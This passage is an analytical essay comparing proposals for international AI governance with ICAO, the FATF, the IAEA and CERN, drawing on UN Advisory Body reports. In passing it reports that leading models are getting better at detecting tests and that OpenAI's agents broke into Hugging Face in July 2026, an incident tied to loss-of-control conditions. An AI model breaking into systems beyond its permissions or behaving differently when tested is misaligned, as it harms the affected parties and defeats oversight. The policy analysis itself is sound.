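The members did not explain the change, but a Microsoft study is a likely source for their box. The box covers the same six institutions as the study (the IPCC, ICAO, the FATF, the FSB, the IAEA and CERN) and repeats its advice not to dwell on which analogy fits best. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton was also involved in both. However, the members had already put functions first in their interim report.

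The members offered the templates for possible later use. They did not recommend an AI agency, and they wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

### A worked example: certifying countries

A more detailed plan had existed for a year in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), two of whose twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The paper proposed an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization. The organization would certify countries rather than companies, and a country would have to regulate advanced civilian AI to an agreed minimum standard to qualify.

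Suppose that a company in an uncertified country trains a powerful model and wants to sell access to it abroad. The plan would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on what a national AI regulator must do, such as requiring safety tests before a release.
2. The organisation audits the company's home country, finds no competent regulator and refuses a certificate. The company's own safety record makes no difference.
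3. Certified countries ban imports that depend on AI from uncertified ones. The company loses its customers there, and so does a carmaker that used the model to design its parts.
4. Certified countries may also stop selling specialised AI chips to the company's home country, which makes its next model harder to train.
5. A certified country that is tempted to keep buying puts its own certificate at risk, if enforcement is a condition of certification.
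6. The company presses its government to set up a regulator, or moves abroad. If the government complies, trade can resume. The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff.

Making enforcement a condition of certification is the cleverest part of the design. Sanctions often weaken because each government wants the others to bear the cost, but under this design governments would have to act together to stop enforcing the rules. The proposal also cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with a trade component were much more likely to succeed.

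Ho and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring more intrusive than self-reporting but less intrusive than international inspections of data centres. Domestic regulators would normally deal with companies, and the organisation would monitor companies itself only where a government wanted it to. A country with leading AI developers would therefore not have to show the developers' secrets to foreign inspectors.

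The audit depends on agreed standards, because auditors must know what adequate oversight of an AI model looks like. Trager and colleagues therefore make their plan conditional on enough international consensus about minimum standards.

The import ban and the export controls on chips also require a market that governments can control. A plane has to land, and officials can see which country it comes from. But nobody can tell by looking at a car part whether a banned model helped to design it, and once a developer has published a model, anyone can copy it. The authors compare the problem to certified timber, which auditors trace through the whole supply chain because certified and uncertified wood look alike. They say digital goods can be marked too, but a model's advice would be much harder to trace than timber. Chips are physical objects with a highly concentrated supply chain, so the export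 controls look more practical than the import ban, provided the few countries in that chain take part.

### Is AI too different from aviation and finance?

The UN AI Advisory Body itself raised the objection that transport technologies are well established and their civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, but that neither is true of general-purpose AI.

The military part of this objection is weaker than it looks. The Chicago Convention excludes aircraft that a state uses for military, customs or police work, whatever their design, so it can cover one transport plane and exclude an identical one. Trager and colleagues would treat AI similarly, excluding only systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act already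 excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that comparable exceptions recur elsewhere. Such exclusions leave a gap, because an army can adopt a civilian model without changing it, and governments often don't publish their rules for military AI.

AI's immaturity is a harder problem. Aviation was also immature in 1944, when no jet airliner had yet flown, and ICAO has kept revising its standards since. But crash investigators can usually work out what went wrong, with help from flight recorders built to ICAO standards, and turn the finding into a rule. AI developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved, and the UN AI panel reported that leading models are getting better at detecting tests. Auditors could easily check whether a country has an AI regulator that tests models before release, but they would find it much harder to judge whether those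 tests measure anything useful.

Canales and colleagues rejected the FATF for different reasons. They objected that its procedures are opaque and that people harmed by its rules cannot seek redress. Banks refuse customers or whole regions they see as risky, which also harms civil society organisations, and compliance costs are a heavy burden for small organisations and poorer countries. Canales and colleagues were less critical of ICAO, and wanted an AI body to copy the flexibility it had shown during the COVID-19 pandemic. But they criticised it for hearing only from aviation organisations, and they worried about political manoeuvring over Taiwan and about the United States' share of its funding, about a fifth.

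An AI body could borrow the FATF's peer reviews without its secrecy by publishing its criteria, taking evidence from civil society and allowing appeals. That would address most of the complaint about accountability, but it would not prevent the harm caused by overreaction, which is part of what makes the grey list work. Governments fear the list because banks treat clients from listed countries as riskier, whatever those clients have done. If cloud companies reacted to an AI list in the same way, a start-up could lose its computing power because of something its government had failed to do. The Advisory Body wanted to help such start-ups, especially in the Global South, when it first cited the FATF.

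### Who should write the standards?

In its 2024 feedback on the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, the United States argued that existing standards organisations should handle AI standards because they had a long record of developing science-based standards. It favoured standards led by the private sector, and asked the body's members to reconsider whether the UN had any role in AI standards beyond the current work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

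The American argument is mostly right about technical standards. Even at ICAO, industry experts work out the details. But standards organisations write rules for companies and other organisations and don't audit governments, whereas ICAO and the FATF do. The argument is therefore a good reason not to have UN officials draft technical specifications, but it has little bearing on whether an international body should review how governments oversee AI.

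The UN AI Advisory Body's final report recommended an AI standards exchange, which avoided most of this dispute because it would not write standards. The exchange would bring together standards organisations, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and find gaps. The advisory body thought this necessary because the standards organisations had no common language, and words such as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed definitions. It wanted a new UN office to help set up the exchange with the ITU, the engineers' association IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

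In the Global Digital Compact, governments called on standards organisations to work together on AI but did not create the exchange as a new body. The ITU has since put an AI Standards Exchange Database online, which covers part of the proposed register.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several joint AI standards published by ISO and the IEC. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Others cover risk management, impact assessment and the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. India has adopted the management and risk standards as national standards. A certificate is useful for showing that a company has procedures in place, but it does not show that the company's models are safe.

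The EU has linked standards to market access more directly. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a system complies with the law if it meets harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO certificate alone does not create that presumption.

Certificates can count across borders only if someone also checks the certifiers. International accreditation networks already do this for other products, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that they must extend to AI. A certificate that several countries accept can open foreign markets to companies and spare them duplicate tests. But these arrangements assess companies and their certifiers, while Trager and colleagues' plan would certify countries. Under that plan, certified countries would refuse a model from a company in a country with no AI regulator, even if the company held every available certificate.

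## Monitoring risks and sharing benefits: the IAEA and CERN models

ICAO's auditors examine a government's laws and regulations. The IAEA's inspectors go further by entering nuclear plants and measuring the nuclear material there. Governments accept this partly because the agency also helps them use nuclear technology, and many people who want an IAEA for AI hope to copy that exchange. CERN, which has no inspectors, lets its members share the cost of research that none of them could afford alone.

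### How the IAEA's bargain works

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give nuclear material to an international agency, which would pass it on to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, but the shared pool of material never came about. Trevor Findlay explains in Microsoft's volume of case studies that more countries started their own nuclear programmes, while the United States and then the Soviet Union preferred to supply their partners directly. The exchange survived in another form, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the agency check, and the agency gives them technical help in return.

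Safeguards were voluntary until the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty made them binding on members without nuclear weapons, but not on the five it recognises as nuclear powers. They work roughly like this:

1. A state declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where.
2. The agency does the accounts. If a plant started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should now hold 90 kg.
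3. Inspectors, of whom there are about 200, visit to check the figures. Between visits the agency relies on seals, video cameras and satellite images, and it also analyses samples.
4. If something is wrong and the state cannot explain it, the 35-member Board of Governors can declare a violation by simple majority. No member has a veto.
5. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, authorise force. The Council's five permanent members do have vetoes.

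Iran shows how long step 4 can take. The agency's head complained that Iran had not given "technically credible explanations" for uranium particles despite years of consultations, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). A Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) tutorial lists Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria among the states the Board has reported to the Council. The agency can detect cheating but depends on the Council to stop it, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons after the Board reported it.

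Accounts also cover only what a state declares. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, the agency negotiated an Additional Protocol, a more intrusive form of safeguards. The protocol is voluntary. Most states have accepted it, but Findlay lists Iran, Syria and Saudi Arabia among those that had not.

### The half that the Advisory Body borrowed

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report drew on the IAEA's work in spreading technology (function 5) and its practices for mutual reassurance (function 6), but not its safeguards. The mutual reassurance practices concern nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and nuclear security (preventing nuclear terrorism).

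These practices are much less binding than safeguards. According to Findlay's account in Microsoft's volume, states promise only their best efforts, and reporting is voluntary. The agency recommends standards, sends missions to assess how states apply them and holds review conferences. Governments did not add mandatory inspections even after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Findlay credits the missions with improving states' performance over time, but says that states tend to agree only on recommended standards weak enough for all of them to accept.

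Even subfunction 15, on monitoring and verification, asks only for "oversight and verification schemes where appropriate" and names no inspection system as a model.

The other model for reporting was the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak could become an international emergency. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The members did not discuss this power, which would be useful for AI because the company responsible for an incident is often the first to know about it and has reasons not to disclose it.

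In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body left incident reporting to its proposed policy dialogue, which is too slow for emergencies. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the Global Dialogue's next session is not until May 2027.

### What CERN pools, and what a "distributed-CERN" would pool

Twelve European governments founded CERN in the early 1950s. They wanted their physicists to compete with those in the United States, who were getting large particle accelerators, and hoped that shared research would bring recent enemies together. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former director-general, describes the arrangements in Microsoft's volume.

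CERN's members pay in cash, in proportion to their national income, and a cap on contributions keeps the largest economies from feeling that they carry the whole project. CERN then buys most of what it needs through open bidding. ITER, the fusion project, relies mainly on contributions in kind, and its costs have risen partly because suppliers in different countries each had to set up production of the same large components.

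CERN has around 3,400 staff and fellows, but more than 13,000 physicists from around the world use its facilities. Their home institutions build many of the detector parts and ship them to CERN. Each member state sends two delegates to the governing Council, typically an official and a scientist. A two-thirds majority can decide most matters, though the delegates usually look for consensus. The finance committee's recommendations also need the support of members that together pay 70% of contributions. CERN does no military research and publishes its results.

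The phrase "distributed-CERN" comes from the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, which says only that such a project would be "networked across diverse states and regions" and could widen access to data, computing power and talent. The final report is more specific, proposing a capacity development network of collaborating centres, ideally one or two in each region, that would train people, share data and lend out otherwise unused computing time. A global fund for AI, with contributions in money and in kind from governments and companies, would help pay for the network. A start-up in a country without a large data centre might use it to train a small model that advises farmers in their own language.

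The members wanted the network to be a "catalyser" of national and regional capabilities, not to concentrate hardware, talent and data in one place. CERN does concentrate them, because its collider is too expensive to duplicate. A distributed version would still share costs and serve visiting users, but it would have no single large machine. It might help a university in a poor country considerably, but it would not produce a public rival to the leading companies' models. The members wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", but acknowledged that they could not promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggled to get.

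The advisory body thought CERN was a better comparison for pooling resources than the IAEA, because the idea of pooling nuclear fuel "did not work out as planned", whereas CERN does pool money, talent and infrastructure. But it also thought that AI, unlike experimental physics, needs a more distributed approach. The report's box on past institutions still lists the IAEA alongside CERN as a model for wider access, probably because the IAEA's technical help reaches developing countries, while CERN's members are nearly all European.

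CERN's member states lose little by publishing everything, because nobody makes much money from the discovery of a new particle. A shared AI laboratory might produce results that were commercially valuable, dangerous or both, which is another difference the advisory body left out. Canales and colleagues recommended CERN as a model for a research body, mainly for its independence and openness, but warned that an AI version would have to balance open access for poorer countries against incentives for companies and states to take part. They also found no way for civil society to influence CERN's decisions.

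### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body gave several reasons for doubting the comparison between AI and nuclear energy. Nuclear technology involves well-defined processes and specific materials, and states control much of the material and infrastructure. "AI" is a vague term for technology with a huge range of uses, and companies as well as states have its most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected weaponised AI to be neither.

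The point about materials seems the most serious, because the IAEA's accounts depend on a plant having 5 kg less plutonium after 5 kg leaves. A thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without removing the original, so this kind of accounting would not reveal the theft.

Inspectors could count chips, though. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and several of them propose regulating hardware for this reason. In one, Mauricio Baker argues that governments could make verification no harder than it has been in nuclear arms control if they focus on things like chips and prepare the methods and institutions early. In another, Girish Sastry and others point out that few companies make advanced chips, which gives governments some leverage. But they concede that chips, which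 are not radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium, and that releasing a trained model's weights could undermine controls on hardware. Inspectors who count chips might therefore learn who could train a powerful model without learning who is running a copy of one.

Most works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. Besides the trouble with software, Hatz lists the IAEA's own difficulties with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the lack of agreement about AI's risks. There was no such disagreement about the danger of atomic bombs after Hiroshima.

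Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because nuclear history gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows them what to avoid and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one work she reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals would see an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead in the same way.

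This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but a much weaker one for building an IAEA for AI. Hatz also selected works written to draw lessons from the nuclear field, so her sample probably under-represents people who think the comparison is a waste of time. Even so, the writers she sampled were very doubtful about copying the agency.

### Does promoting AI conflict with policing it?

Canales and colleagues had a different objection, which would apply even if inspections worked. They called the IAEA's mandate "potentially contradictory" because the agency promotes nuclear energy while trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. They thought an AI body with the same mandate would struggle to impose binding safeguards on dangerous uses in some countries while encouraging the rest of the world to use more AI. They added that the IAEA cannot criticise its members' nuclear power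 industries.

Findlay takes almost the opposite view in Microsoft's volume, arguing that the bargain between developed and developing countries can decide whether a new regime succeeds. Developing countries accept monitoring that intrudes on their sovereignty in return for technical cooperation. If the IAEA stopped offering this help, it would lose one of its main ways of persuading them to accept monitoring.

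Both arguments have some force, but they apply to different parts of the agency's work. An agency that promotes nuclear power has a reason to tolerate unsafe reactors, but much less reason to ignore missing plutonium, since a diversion to weapons would discredit the industry. An AI regime could also divide the work between two organisations, one providing computing power and training and the other carrying out inspections. States that refused inspections would lose access to the help.

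The bargain has a bigger problem when applied to AI. The IAEA's binding safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons, which also benefit most from its help. An AI regime would mainly need to inspect the countries with the most advanced models, above all the United States and China, and they don't need a UN fund to get computing power. The bargain might persuade dozens of countries that have little to inspect. Their agreement would matter more if many of them later became able to build dangerous models. For now, the United States and China would need another reason to accept inspectors, such as wanting to see inside each other's laboratories.

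The UN AI Advisory Body did not make its proposed network or fund conditional on safeguards. It suggested that a future agreement on "red lines" might include CERN-like commitments to pool research and share benefits "as part of the bargain", but did not specify who would give up what.

### Why there was no recommendation for an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body explained in paragraph 181 of its final report that it did not recommend an agency because nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of verification and enforcement, and because member states had little desire for an expensive new organisation. The body preferred to focus on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

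In March 2024, the United States called new UN bodies on AI premature. Governments later created the scientific panel without American support, and the panel can read published research without permission. An inspection agency would be harder to set up without that support, because its inspectors could not enter an American data centre unless the United States let them.

The members still sketched what an agency might do if governments changed their minds. Paragraph 209 lists six possible functions:

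- developing standards and norms for AI safety;
- monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
- receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse;
- verifying compliance with international obligations;
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents;
- promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

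This is much closer to the IAEA than anything in the interim report. It includes verification and puts promotion and policing in one organisation, which Canales and colleagues had advised against. The members did not say whether inspectors would examine chips, models or companies' records, and that choice is the hardest part of the design.

In paragraph 207, the advisory body named three developments that might justify starting formal negotiations: the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain; the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state; and signs of "superintelligence", which it said was absent from the AI of 2024.

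These thresholds are vague. The members suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question, but left any decision to member states. One could argue that the "prospect" of uncontrollable AI already exists, especially since the UN AI panel found that the conditions for losing control had come together in the Hugging Face incident. One could also argue that it doesn't, because the incident ended and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The final report gives no way to decide between these readings.

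The members also warned that, given AI's speed, it might be too late to respond once a threat had emerged. Their own precedents support the warning, since binding IAEA safeguards came 25 years after Hiroshima and the Chemical Weapons Convention came 94 years after the first Hague Convention.

### Calls for an agency in late 2026

Interest in an agency grew quickly in September 2026. A contender to succeed Guterres wanted AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The next day, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the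 chemical weapons ban.

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a statement that went further than the Advisory Body had. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they asked companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN member states to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore.

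The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. In Microsoft's volume, Findlay advises starting with most of the important players, because waiting for everybody would give each of them a veto. But an agency without the United States and China would have few of the most important developers to inspect. The signatories could still require outside testing before AI is sold in their own markets, much as aviation regulators restrict access to their markets.

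Not signing does not always mean opposition. Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The American government was moving in another direction. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

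In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. This is the old objection about software, and the signatories of the September statement did not answer it, since they did not say how their proposed body would verify anything.

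On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged member states to set up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight. The Brussels Times does not report that any government committed to one.

AI incident reporting is fragmented. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to European regulators, and the OECD runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Unlike the health regulations, neither requires governments worldwide to warn one another.

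The proposals for sharing benefits have also moved slowly. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised partnerships to build AI capacity but did not create the network or the fund that the Advisory Body had proposed. Instead, they asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Guterres was still appealing for a global fund, with a target of $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary, whereas CERN's members must pay a share every year.
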